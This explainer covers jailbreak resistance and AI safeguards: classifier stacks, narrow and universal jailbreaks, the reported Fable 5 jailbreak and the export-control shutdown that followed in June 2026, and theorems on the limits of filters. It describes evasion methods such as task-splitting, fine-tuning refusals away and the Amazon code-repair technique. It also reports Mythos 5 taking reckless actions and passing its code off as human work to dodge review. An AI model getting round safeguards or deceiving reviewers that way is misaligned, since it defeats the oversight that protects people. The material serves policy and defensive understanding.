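# Jailbreak resistance as a regulatory standard for AI models

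## What a jailbreak is and how AI models are guarded

A jailbreak is a way of prompting an AI model to produce output that its safeguards should have blocked. Safeguards are measures to keep people from misusing a model's dangerous abilities, such as training the model to refuse harmful requests, filtering its inputs and outputs, limiting who may use it, or monitoring use afterwards. People have jailbroken chatbots since the first public ones appeared. Governments took a closer interest once models became good enough at hacking and biology that a jailbreak could help someone do serious damage. In June 2026, the US government's reaction to one reported jailbreak led Anthropic to take its new model, Claude Fable 5, offline for more than two weeks.

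An absolute standard for jailbreak resistance would let a company offer a model only if nobody can jailbreak it. A graded standard would require a stated level of resistance, measured by how much effort a jailbreak takes or how much harm a successful one would allow.

### What a model can do and what its users can get

Training gives a model its abilities, and safeguards limit which of them a given user can reach, sometimes severely. In June 2026, Anthropic provided an unusually clear example by releasing one set of weights (the numbers, also called parameters, that training adjusts and that determine how a model responds) as two products. It released Claude Mythos 5, with the cybersecurity safeguards off, to a small group of vetted partners who defend important software, and Claude Fable 5, with the safeguards on, to the general public.

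Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which reports the company's tests of both products, includes a test that shows the difference. Testers gave each model known crashes in the Firefox browser's JavaScript engine, with some of the browser's other defenses removed, and asked for a working exploit, meaning a program that uses a flaw to take control. Mythos 5 produced one in 221 of 250 attempts, or 88%. Claude Opus 4.8, an older and weaker public model, succeeded in 8.8%. A user of Fable 5 can expect roughly the Opus result, since the safeguards detect this kind of work and pass it to Opus 4.8. In a second test of exploit writing, the safeguards flagged 407 of 410 runs, though only after an average of 27 steps.

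A jailbreak gives the user access to abilities the model already has, so the same trick can be much more alarming on a strong model than on a weak one.

### One harmful request, layer by layer

Suppose someone wants a model to write ransomware, a program that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. The model is hosted, meaning users can reach it only through its provider's servers. Every step happens on those servers, so the provider has several chances to stop the request.

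Providers can begin guarding a model before a user types anything, by verifying identities, releasing the model to a small group first, and reserving lightly guarded versions for professionals they have vetted. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, lists weaknesses in these checks. Applicants can fabricate credentials, people change employers, and legitimate organizations have dishonest insiders. Strict vetting also shuts out small organizations that lack the staff to pass it. Providers cannot vet every user of a product for the general public this closely, so a stranger who wants to misuse it can probably get an account.

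The request then goes to an input classifier. A classifier is a smaller AI system that checks requests or answers and blocks those it classifies as harmful. A direct request for ransomware is easy to catch. In its report, the Forum warns that it is harder to catch users who split a task into steps that each look innocent, or who spread those steps over several accounts. Some facts are also not in the text, such as who owns the computer that the user wants to break into.

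If the classifier lets the request through, the model itself may still refuse. Developers train models to refuse after the models have acquired their general abilities, by showing them examples of good refusals and by rewarding the answers that human raters, or another AI system, prefer. The Frontier Model Forum notes in an earlier report on safeguards that this training changes surface behavior and leaves the underlying ability in place. A model that refuses a plain request may comply when the user rewords it, splits it up or changes its context. If developers train a model too hard to refuse, it also turns away ordinary medical questions.

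An output classifier then checks the answer. In some systems it does this while the model is still writing and can stop the answer partway. It may catch ransomware even when the request was disguised well enough to pass the first check. But it can miss material that is harmful only in context, such as code that encrypts files, which looks much the same in ransomware as in a backup tool.

Providers sometimes combine these checks. For Fable 5, Anthropic screens all traffic with a probe, a very small classifier that takes the model's activations as input. Activations are the intermediate numbers the model computes while processing text. Anthropic sends flagged traffic to a larger classifier and uses both classifiers' results to decide whether to block the conversation. When a conversation is blocked, users of most Anthropic products get an answer from the weaker Opus model instead of a refusal.

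The last safeguard is monitoring, in which software and staff review past use for patterns that no single message reveals, such as a user's questions about an attack technique growing steadily more specific. The provider can end the session, send the case to a human reviewer, close the account or, in severe cases, call the police. These steps come after the model has answered, so they limit repetition but cannot undo the first leak. Human review is slow and intrudes on privacy, and a banned user may return under another name. Monitoring also needs records, which some business customers do not want a provider to hold. Anthropic lets eligible customers use Fable 5.1, a successor to Fable 5, with no data retention until it finishes a system that stores the records on the customer's own infrastructure.

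These layers weaken without maintenance, because attackers keep finding new techniques. In its *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, the British government's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models, therefore counts maintenance as a separate type of safeguard, alongside access controls and controls inside the system.

### Why providers stack safeguards

Each layer misses some attacks, so providers use several, an approach that security engineers call defense in depth. *From Alignment to Access Control* (2026) uses the common comparison to stacked slices of Swiss cheese, where the next slice covers a hole in the one before it. The paper also warns that some practitioners mistake a single well-trained model for the whole stack, and it calls such a model a donut because it is one slice with a hole in it.

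*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) sets out the arithmetic behind stacking layers of safeguards. If layer *i* misses an attack with probability *m*<sub>i</sub>, and the layers fail independently, the attack gets through with a probability equal to the product of all the *m*<sub>i</sub>. Three independent layers that each miss one harmful request in ten would together miss one in a thousand.

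Independence is a strong assumption, because attackers look for a disguise that gets past every layer at once. If the three layers in the example all miss the same requests, the stack misses one request in ten, just as a single layer would. Real systems fall somewhere between that figure and the one for independent layers. The multiplication also assumes that each layer can block a request by itself, but in Fable 5 the classifier checks only requests that the probe has flagged. This takes less computation than running a large classifier on every request. The classifier can correct the probe when it flags something harmless, but it cannot catch what the probe missed.

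### Dual use, false positives and uplift

Much of the difficulty comes from dual use, meaning that the same ability serves lawful and harmful ends. In cybersecurity, the standard example is scanning code for flaws, which companies do routinely to defend their software and intruders do to prepare attacks. In biology, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the example of live vaccines, which scientists can make only by growing the pathogen they want to protect against. The blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on toxic components of snake venom.

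In such fields, the wording of a request often does not show whether it is harmful. Wybitul (2025) argues in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* that a system that looks only at content will inevitably refuse some legitimate users and let some harmful requests through. The paper proposes sorting answers into risk categories and releasing each category only to people with matching credentials, such as a post at a research institution. Anthropic takes a similar view of exploit writing, which is a normal part of a professional security tester's work. The company planned to block exploit writing on Fable 5 until it had better ways to limit access to people it can trust.

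A false positive is a harmless request that a safeguard blocks. Any classifier can be set to catch more harm, but it will then produce more false positives. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately sets its classifiers to block a band of requests that are probably harmless, so that a request has to look clearly safe to get through. Anthropic calls this band the safety margin, and made it much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

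Where to draw the line depends partly on uplift, meaning how much a model adds to a person's ability to do harm beyond the tools already available. For example, Anthropic wants Fable 5's classifiers to stop the model from finding software flaws that other widely available models cannot find, and it regards flaws those models can find as low-risk. So a task can become low-risk as competing models improve. In biology, the company judged that Fable 5 could give a weapons maker significant uplift, and it launched the model with almost all biology questions blocked.

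Uplift is easier to define than to measure. The Frontier Model Forum found that its members' safety policies use the terms "significant," "meaningful" or "material" uplift without agreed meanings, so each developer has to use its own judgment.

### Narrow and universal jailbreaks

A narrow jailbreak unblocks one forbidden task or a few, while a universal jailbreak is a single technique that unblocks a whole class of them. Suppose a library's chatbot must never reveal how a novel ends. One reader discovers that asking for a certain character's obituary makes the chatbot reveal the ending of one detective story. This jailbreak is narrow because it doesn't work for any other book. Another reader finds a universal jailbreak, a paragraph that can be pasted in front of any question to get the ending of any book in the catalogue.

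A universal jailbreak called "Do Anything Now" circulated soon after the launch of ChatGPT. Users could attach the prompt to almost any question, whether about hacking, weapons or sexual content, according to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Developers have since added classifiers around their models, so an attacker now has to get past several systems with the same prompt.

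Breadth matters because serious harm usually takes many steps. An attacker with a narrow jailbreak may need a new one for each step, while a universal jailbreak works for all of them. Breadth is one of several factors in proposed severity scales. Anthropic also describes minor jailbreaks, which reach only into the safety margin and so give the user something that was probably harmless anyway.

Developers look for jailbreaks through red-teaming, authorized attempts to break a system's safeguards in order to measure and improve them. The attackers may be employees, outside firms, government institutes or members of the public competing for a reward. Before the launch of Fable 5, the firm 10a Labs tried known techniques on a ransomware task for about 20 hours without success. It reported that the classifiers reacted to the overall pattern of an operation as its pieces came together, not only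 to suspicious keywords. Anthropic says most such outside testers worked on a version of Opus 4.8 with very similar safeguards, so the result is indirect evidence about Fable 5.

Two other kinds of incident are often called jailbreaks or confused with them. One is the leak of a system prompt, the standing instructions that a provider gives a model before the user's first message. Some users enjoy getting a model to repeat these instructions. Anthropic does not count such leaks as a cybersecurity risk and publishes its own system prompts.

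The other is misbehavior that nobody asked for, which could occur even in a model that resists every jailbreak. According to the System Card, Mythos 5 sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions while pursuing a user's goal, without anyone trying to get around a safeguard. In one example, it tried to pass off its code as a human's work to avoid a second review. Developers treat this as misalignment, where a model acts in ways its makers did not intend. They limit the damage by restricting what the model can access and requiring human approval for risky steps.

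### When anyone can download the model

Most of the layers described so far exist only because users reach the model through a provider. An open-weight model has no such intermediary, because anyone can download its parameters, run them and alter them. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) prefer "open-weight" to "open source" because most such releases leave out the training data and training process.

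Anyone who downloads a model's weights can run it on their own machines, without the provider's access checks, classifiers and monitoring. The model's trained refusals remain, but the user can remove them by fine-tuning, which is further training on a small set of chosen examples. The Frontier Model Forum notes that a few dozen pairs of harmful questions and answers are sometimes enough. Once the refusals are gone, the user doesn't need a jailbreak. Fine-tuning for a harmless purpose can also unintentionally weaken refusals.

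Tse and colleagues point out that a company can openly release a closed model at any time but cannot reverse an open release. It also cannot see what people do with their copies, and a repaired version protects only those who choose to install it. One person can remove a model's safeguards and share the result with thousands of others. Tse and colleagues add that running and retraining the largest models takes so much computing power and skill that the risk comes mainly from well-resourced groups.

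Developers can try to make the weights safer, for example by removing dangerous material from the training data so that a jailbreak has less ability to unlock. Dual use is again a difficulty, because texts about pathogens also help a model assist with vaccines. A determined user can also put missing knowledge back through the prompt or through fine-tuning. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) includes an encouraging result from OpenAI, which used some protective techniques on its open gpt-oss models and reported that even versions fine-tuned for harm stayed below its thresholds for high capability. The same report cites research in which retraining on harmful examples disabled safeguards, and it describes their strength against real attackers as uncertain. Public evidence is thin partly because developers publish little. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*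 (2026) reviewed the documentation of open-weight models and found that it generally did not report whether the models resist tampering or had been tested for it.

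## How a reported jailbreak took Claude Fable 5 offline in June 2026

On Friday, June 12, 2026, three days after launching Claude Fable 5, Anthropic withdrew it from every user because the US Commerce Department had just barred foreign nationals from using it without a license. Anthropic could do this in a single evening because the model is hosted. Researchers at Amazon had reported a jailbreak that officials considered a threat to national security. Anthropic and the government have given different accounts of what the government asked the company to do about it. Guaranteeing that nobody will ever find another jailbreak is much harder than fixing a known one, which is ordinary maintenance, and Anthropic suspects that no developer can currently offer such a guarantee.

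### From launch to shutdown

Anthropic released Fable 5 and its less guarded counterpart, Mythos 5, on Tuesday, June 9. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, published three days later, says that the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute, private firms and the company's own staff had spent thousands of hours in total attacking the safeguards before launch. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* cites a source close to the company as saying that Anthropic had told the government about the planned release several times and heard no objection. A person close to the company also told Reuters that the government had approved the launch, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

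The government had no settled procedure for giving such approval. President Trump had signed an executive order on June 2 to create a voluntary program for testing models before release, but the program was not due to start until July 31, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *The Once And Future Fable #3*.

That week, researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, tested Fable 5, found what they described as a jailbreak, and told Anthropic. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reconstructs what followed from interviews with more than half a dozen people. On Thursday, June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about another subject. They encouraged him to take it to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was leading the administration's response to Mythos. Jassy told Bessent about the jailbreak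 the same day, but stressed that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all the leading models.

Other reports differ on the details. The Financial Times, which Mowshowitz quotes, dated Jassy's conversation to Friday and reported that his concerns were broad rather than specific to Anthropic. Axios reported that at least five other companies also called officials. Accounts also differ on why Amazon ran the test. One describes it as routine, while an anonymous source told Mowshowitz that the White House had asked for it.

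Officials spent hours early on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model, an official told Axios. A source at the company said the government called at 1 p.m. and gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take down both models, citing a national security threat without further details. A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 p.m. By about 10 p.m. both models were offline.

### Why a rule about foreign nationals shut out everyone

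Lutnick's letter required Anthropic to get a license before exporting or transferring the Mythos or Fable models to any destination abroad or to any "foreign person," wherever that person was, but it did not ban Fable 5 outright.

The rule applied inside the United States because US export law treats giving a controlled technology to a foreign national there as an export, known as a deemed export. The license requirement covered a Canadian programmer working for an American bank, for example, as well as Anthropic's own foreign employees. The order took effect at once, and Lutnick warned of criminal and civil penalties for breaking it. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it blocked everyone instead of only foreign nationals. Its older models stayed available.

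Lutnick seems to have intended this result. Mowshowitz quotes a Wall Street Journal report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Lutnick in a call that evening that the company would not be able to keep the model available. According to people familiar with the call, Lutnick replied, "That's the point." The administration also turned down a request from the British prime minister to exempt British nationals and companies.

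The order also cut off the vetted partners who were using Mythos 5 to find and fix flaws in important software. Amazon's report concerned the safeguards on Fable 5, and these partners already had lawful access to the model without most of those safeguards. A jailbreak of Fable 5 was therefore no obvious reason to end their access, though officials had separate worries about who was using Mythos.

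### What Amazon's researchers obtained

Amazon declined to discuss its conversations with the government, and officials published few details. Most public knowledge of the report comes from Anthropic and Katie Moussouris, founder of the security firm Luta Security. Anthropic showed a copy to Moussouris, who has advised the government on cybersecurity and serves on a Commerce Department technical committee. She told The Atlantic that Anthropic was not paying her (quoted in Willison, 2026).

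Moussouris describes the experiment in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. The researchers used open-source code with publicly known flaws, along with new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused to review this code for security problems but did repair it. The researchers then took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts that tested the repairs. Moussouris considers this normal defensive work and denies that it was a bypass. People who defend software need a model to find a flaw, fix it and confirm that the fix works.

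Anthropic gave a slightly more serious description when it announced the model's return on June 30. It said the technique had led Fable 5 to identify a number of software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit them. This may be the same material that Moussouris describes, since a script that tests a repair often tries to trigger the original flaw. The wording still matters, because a working demonstration of an attack sounds much less innocent than a test.

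Kahn (2026) explains in *‘Fix this code’* that a model has to find a flaw before repairing it, so an attacker could use the same process to locate weak points in someone else's software.

Anthropic mainly argued in its defense that the technique gave attackers nothing new. When the company gave other models the same tasks, Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the flaws that Fable 5 had found. Every model it tested could write the demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small, cheap Anthropic model. Anthropic considered the jailbreak minor because it reached only into the safety margin.

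This is good evidence that Amazon's researchers obtained little of value to an attacker, but weaker evidence about what others could have done with the technique. If weak models can solve a set of tasks, a strong model's success on them does not show whether its strongest abilities were accessible. Mowshowitz proposed a direct test. Someone would take real, unpatched software with an exploitable flaw that Mythos had found but Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 had missed. Without knowing in advance where to look, they would try to find and exploit the flaw using Fable 5 and Amazon's technique. Other people would try with the weaker models, and any advantage for Fable 5 would be uplift. Anthropic stated that the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, but its announcement did not describe such a test.

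The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department office that evaluates advanced AI models, later tested Fable 5's launch safeguards and the improved ones that Anthropic built afterwards. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong." That judgment of the original safeguards is striking because the Commerce Department had ordered the restrictions, but the public learned of it from Anthropic, the company being evaluated.

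### The government's case

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science and technology advisers, gave the administration's side in a June 13 post on X. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) covers the post, and Mowshowitz's *The Once And Future Fable* quotes it at length with critical commentary.

Sacks mainly argued that Fable is Mythos with guardrails, so if the guardrails fail, people who should not have Mythos's hacking abilities can get them. He is right that only the safeguards separate the two models. Officials who heard on Thursday that someone had bypassed those safeguards could not have known by Friday how broadly the method would work.

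Sacks also argued that Anthropic could hardly dismiss a way around Fable's guardrails as not serious after it had promoted the idea that Mythos was dangerous, asked for regulation and championed those guardrails. He said the company was responsible for patching any vulnerability, "big or small." He wrote that the administration had asked Amodei to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model and that Amodei had refused. In his account, Anthropic had put its consumer product ahead of safety, and the administration had then imposed the controls reluctantly.

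Other officials made the same complaint about the company's attitude. One blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in handling the problem for damaging the government's trust, according to Lawrence (2026), in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that none of this would have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access instead of treating it as an isolated case. Even Mowshowitz, who considered the order absurd, thought Anthropic should have taken the model down while it argued its case.

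A pause would have hurt Anthropic, but much less than what followed. It is harder to say whether the evidence justified asking for one. Anthropic wrote on June 12 that the government had given it only verbal evidence of one narrow jailbreak. It objected that this did not justify recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people, and warned that applying the same standard across the industry would essentially halt new releases.

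Critics also asked why the government had acted against Fable 5 but not against other models that could do the same tasks. An administration official told Axios that no other model had passed the bar that Mythos set. That answer is consistent if the technique might have unlocked Mythos's full abilities, but it is much less convincing if the technique could only produce what GPT-5.5 already gives anyone who asks.

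Mowshowitz reports that defenders of the order answered this point with an analogy. If a bear gets out of its cage and tramples a flower bed, they argued, the keeper should worry about the open cage and not the flowers. He would accept this kind of reasoning in many other AI safety cases. He rejects it here because he thinks the cage was never open, since the model did what its makers designed it to do.

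The jailbreak was probably not the only motive. In his letter, Lutnick cited the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models. According to the White House account in Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), the administration had first threatened export controls a couple of weeks earlier, after learning that an organization abroad with ties to the Chinese Communist Party had access to Mythos. The administration had approved a list of 111 organizations that could use Mythos, and Anthropic later told officials that it had added about 50 more, according to a Washington Post report cited by Herrera and Nolan. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of links to China. A source close to Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that the company had quickly cut off a global telecommunications firm at the government's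 request. The Post also reported that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 launched.

*White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cites a person familiar with the matter who said that suspicion of a China-linked group partly motivated the order. Anthropic responded that officials had not raised Chinese access to Mythos when they discussed the Fable jailbreak. Both statements could be true, since officials may have had a concern they did not mention.

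Anthropic was also suing the Pentagon at the time. It had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the government had responded by putting it on a national security blacklist. Sacks denied any connection with that dispute.

### What the government demanded

Accounts of the government's demand fall into three versions, and a company would have to do something quite different to satisfy each.

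| Demand | Who described it | What would satisfy it |
|---|---|---|
| Take the models down | An official and an Anthropic source, both speaking to Axios | Switching them off |
| Fix this jailbreak or withdraw the model | Sacks; Herrera and Nolan | A safeguard that blocks the reported technique |
| Build guardrails that nobody can bypass | Press accounts that Herrera and Nolan cite | Possibly nothing |

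On June 12, the first two were nearly equivalent. Anthropic eventually fixed the problem by training a new classifier, which it could hardly have done in 90 minutes. A company told to fix or remove a model by mid-afternoon can realistically only remove it. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites a Politico report that Amodei resisted requests to pull Fable voluntarily. This supports Sacks's claim of a refusal as far as withdrawal is concerned, but does not settle whether Anthropic also refused to work on a fix. Anthropic's statement that night does not mention a request for a fix and describes the situation as a misunderstanding.

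The demand for unbreakable guardrails comes from reports about the following week, when Anthropic's technical staff were in Washington for talks. Herrera and Nolan write that, according to press accounts, officials were insisting on guardrails for Fable that users could not get around. Reuters described the aim more loosely, as assurances that nobody could use the models to harm the United States. None of these reports quotes an official stating the demand in those words. It may have been a negotiating position, a journalist's paraphrase of a more modest demand, or the wish of an official who did not know how jailbreaks work.

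The day after the shutdown, Mowshowitz wrote that Anthropic could probably block one technique within days, but that nobody could promise that no jailbreak of that level would ever appear again. He could not tell which of the two officials wanted. Sacks's post suggests the first, since he hoped to see the issue remedied and Fable back in general release as soon as possible. But his phrase about patching every vulnerability, big or small, could also imply an open-ended duty, under which each new discovery could take a model offline until its maker had dealt with it.

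According to Anthropic, Lutnick's letter gave no specific details of the national security concern, so the company could not tell from it what would get the license requirement lifted.

### The settlement

Anthropic's technical staff were in Washington by Sunday, June 14. The same day, more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the government in an open letter to lift the controls. On Monday, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross joined a meeting with the company at the Commerce Department. By Tuesday the talks had reached an impasse. On Thursday, June 18, Politico reported that the two sides were working on a deal that would include a joint framework for judging how dangerous future jailbreaks are.

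Mythos 5 came back first, while Fable 5 stayed offline. On June 26, Lutnick sent a second letter that removed the license requirement for a list of approved organizations. He wrote that talks with Anthropic had "yielded significant progress," according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). According to Bove, the list included more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. The letter also allowed foreign employees of these organizations and of Anthropic to use the model.

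Mythos 5 returned before Fable 5, despite being less guarded, because the government could name everyone who would receive it, which was not possible for a product open to the public. Around the same time, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request, so officials were by then applying a similar approach to a second company.

On June 30, Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes his announcement, where he referred to an evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the models. Diversion means that controlled technology reaches people who should not have it. Anthropic restored public access to Fable 5 on July 1, after almost 19 days offline.

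For the technical part of the settlement, Anthropic worked with the government to train a new classifier to recognize the behavior in Amazon's report. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, and that in the rest the model may give some information, but not enough detail to help an attacker.

Moussouris had predicted that nobody could meaningfully fix this behavior and that any attempt would make the model worse for defenders. She seems to have been wrong about the first point, at least for the specific technique in the report. She was at least partly right about the second, since Anthropic acknowledges that the new classifier blocks more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Blocked requests go to Opus 4.8, which Anthropic had just shown could find the same flaws, so in this case the classifier mainly determines which model handles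 the request.

Anthropic also made three commitments, according to a copy of Lutnick's letter that Reuters saw (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). The company agreed to detect and address security risks proactively, to cooperate with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models, and to report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the restrictions if circumstances changed or Anthropic did not keep its commitments.

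Anthropic's own list of commitments is longer and more specific. It promised to give designated government partners early access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards, so the partners can run their own tests before a broad release. It will also notify officials of significant jailbreaks and share the new safeguards it builds in response. It promised staff and computing power for joint research, and work toward a voluntary industry-wide security standard. Separately, it began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners to draft a scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks.

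These terms meet the demand to fix the reported jailbreak and add a process for handling the next one, but they would not satisfy a demand for guardrails that nobody can bypass. In the same announcement, Anthropic wrote that it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to jailbreaks and that it expects people to find more in its own. Officials still lifted the controls. Whatever they had asked for during the talks, they accepted safeguards that block one known technique at a very high rate, along with early warning and the power to intervene again.

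### Legal doubts and the later official account

The government had never used export-control law this way. According to the law firm Mayer Brown, in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Lutnick relied on two powers. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and the Commerce Department's export regulations allow it to inform a company that it needs a license when there is an unacceptable risk of diversion to military intelligence users in certain countries.

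The main doubt is whether using a hosted model counts as an export. A foreign customer sends text to a server and gets text back, while the model stays where it is. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department's Bureau of Industry and Security said that remote access to software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Congress was considering a bill to give the bureau power over remote access, which suggests that some lawmakers thought it lacked that power. Mayer Brown adds that the military intelligence rule applies to specific countries, while Lutnick used it to cover every foreign person. But the firm accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities give the government's concern a factual basis.

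Anthropic complied with the order. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on June 23 to have the order struck down. The government withdrew the controls a week later.

The fullest official account since then came in July, when Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, testified before the House Committee on Foreign Affairs. S&P Global (2026) reported that Kessler would neither confirm nor deny that Jassy had raised concerns with the White House. He said the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. When members pressed him on whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he said that was the job of CAISI, another part of the department. He also confirmed that the letter had not gone through interagency review, which he said the law did not require.

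Kessler's testimony is hard to reconcile with Sacks's post. Sacks described a specific jailbreak, a request to fix it and a refusal, while Kessler described a general judgment about risk. Both could be true if Amazon's report prompted officials to act on worries they already had. By Sacks's account, another developer can avoid such an order by promptly fixing what testers find, but by Kessler's, that might not be enough. Asked how the government would get the next company to cooperate with a voluntary program, Kessler said that developers now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of their models.

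## Why no AI model has been shown to be impossible to jailbreak

Anthropic suspects that no developer can currently rule out every jailbreak, which is about as strong a claim as the evidence allows. Researchers have proved several theorems about the limits of safeguards, but none of them shows that every useful model can be jailbroken. No one has shown that any particular useful model is impossible to jailbreak, either. The stronger evidence for Anthropic's suspicion comes from actual attacks. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found broad jailbreaks in every system it tested up to the end of 2025.

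### A theorem about trained refusals

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, analyzed a model on its own, with no filters around it. They describe the model as a mixture of two sources of text, one well behaved and one badly behaved:

*P* = α*P*<sub>−</sub> + (1 − α)*P*<sub>+</sub>

Here *P* is the probability that the model gives to each possible text, and α is the weight of the badly behaved source *P*<sub>−</sub> before the user types anything. Training a model to refuse makes α smaller. By assumption, every sentence has a score between −1 and +1 for some behavior, such as politeness, and the two sources differ enough to tell apart.

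Their main theorem is that if α is above zero, some prompt will make the whole model behave almost as badly as the bad source. A prompt of this many sentences is enough:

(1/β)(log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 4)

The number β measures how much an average sentence reveals about which source it came from, and ε is how far the model's behavior may still be from the bad source's. Each sentence in a prompt is evidence that shifts the odds between the two sources, so enough sentences favoring the bad source can overcome any starting odds except zero.

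The length of the prompt needed to elicit bad behavior grows with log(1/α), so making the behavior rarer lengthens that prompt only slowly. Experiments on Meta's Llama models gave estimates of 18 to 30 for log(1/α) and 5 to 20 for β. With those values, making a behavior a million times rarer would add at most about three sentences to the prompt. Some common defenses also have a limited effect. A fixed instruction to behave well, placed before the user's text, lengthens the necessary prompt in proportion to the instruction's own length. Generating *n* answers and keeping the best one adds only a term that grows with log *n*.

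The researchers checked the theory on a Llama 2 chat model with 13 billion parameters. It stopped behaving well after roughly three sentences, close to what they had calculated. They could not extract the two sources from a real model, so they used fine-tuned models as stand-ins. They also tested personality traits such as agreeableness, which are very different from weapon instructions because a model can become unpleasant without giving correct or useful technical help.

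The theorem has two important gaps when applied to commercial products. It covers a model with fixed weights but doesn't cover classifiers that check the conversation from outside. It also doesn't apply if α is exactly zero, as it might be if the model never learned the dangerous material. Developers can try to achieve this by filtering the training data. In October 2026, AISI reported that such filtering was effective and selective in open-weight protein models, but might not survive fine-tuning. The paper that presents the theorem also suggests limiting prompt length as a guardrail. The limit would have to be very short to help much, but people routinely give models whole documents to read.

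### Theorems about filters

*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons to doubt that a filter can catch all the bad behavior that training might leave.

The first comes from Rice's theorem, a result in the theory of computation. It shows that no general procedure can read the text of any program and always determine correctly whether the program behaves in a given way. A filter that had to recognize all malicious software would need such a procedure. The authors acknowledge that the theorem strictly applies to idealized computers with unlimited memory, but they cite the long and imperfect history of virus detection as evidence that the problem is also hard on real machines.

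Their second theorem does cover texts of limited length. It assumes that a model can rewrite its answer using any reversible transformation the user specifies, and that the filter cannot determine which transformations the user can undo. Any innocent-looking answer might then be an encoded harmful one, so a filter based on the meaning of answers would have to allow everything or block everything.

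The first assumption did not fully hold for the models of 2023, which often made mistakes when following complicated instructions. The authors expected that tools for running code would bring models closer to meeting it, and today's models are far more capable. The other assumption is easier to avoid, because a filter can examine the question and the answer together. The authors have no comparable theorem for that case, but they argue that a filter reading questions would run into the first problem again whenever a question contained a program.

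They do describe one safe design, in which the provider approves every possible input or output in advance, but it would be much less useful than a chatbot. They also note that users can combine harmless answers into something harmful, which defeats even a filter that judges every answer correctly. They therefore recommend treating misuse as a computer security problem, with access controls and user monitoring, and this is roughly how developers now treat it.

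*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves its main theorem using time-lock puzzles, which are cryptographic messages that a sender can seal quickly but nobody can open without a set amount of computation. A filter normally has to run faster than the model it protects, since otherwise it would add too much computation. The theorem states that for any sufficiently varied source of harmless prompts, there is a model and a source of harmful prompts that such a filter cannot tell from the harmless ones, because only the model has time to open the puzzle.

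Two further theorems cover the case where the model cooperates with the attacker. In one, they share a secret key, and in the other, the model has a public key that the filter also knows. In both cases, the attacker can get past a much wider range of filters, including slow ones, as long as the filter's running time is polynomial, meaning it grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length.

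In a fourth theorem, the authors prove that for every model there is another model of similar speed whose answers are harmful by some standard, yet no efficient filter can distinguish them from the first model's answers. This holds even if the filter has more computing time than the model. They also prove a more limited result about filters that rewrite prompts instead of rejecting them.

These results all depend on unproved cryptographic assumptions. The main theorem and the theorem about answers assume that time-lock puzzles exist. The shared-key theorem assumes that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and the public-key theorem assumes secure public-key encryption. Proving that one-way functions exist would also settle whether P equals NP, a famous open question. Much of everyday computer security relies on similar assumptions. The theorems only require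 that some secure scheme exists, so breaking one scheme would not refute them. It could still matter for the examples. The original time-lock puzzle uses the product of two large primes, and a sufficiently large quantum computer could open it early.

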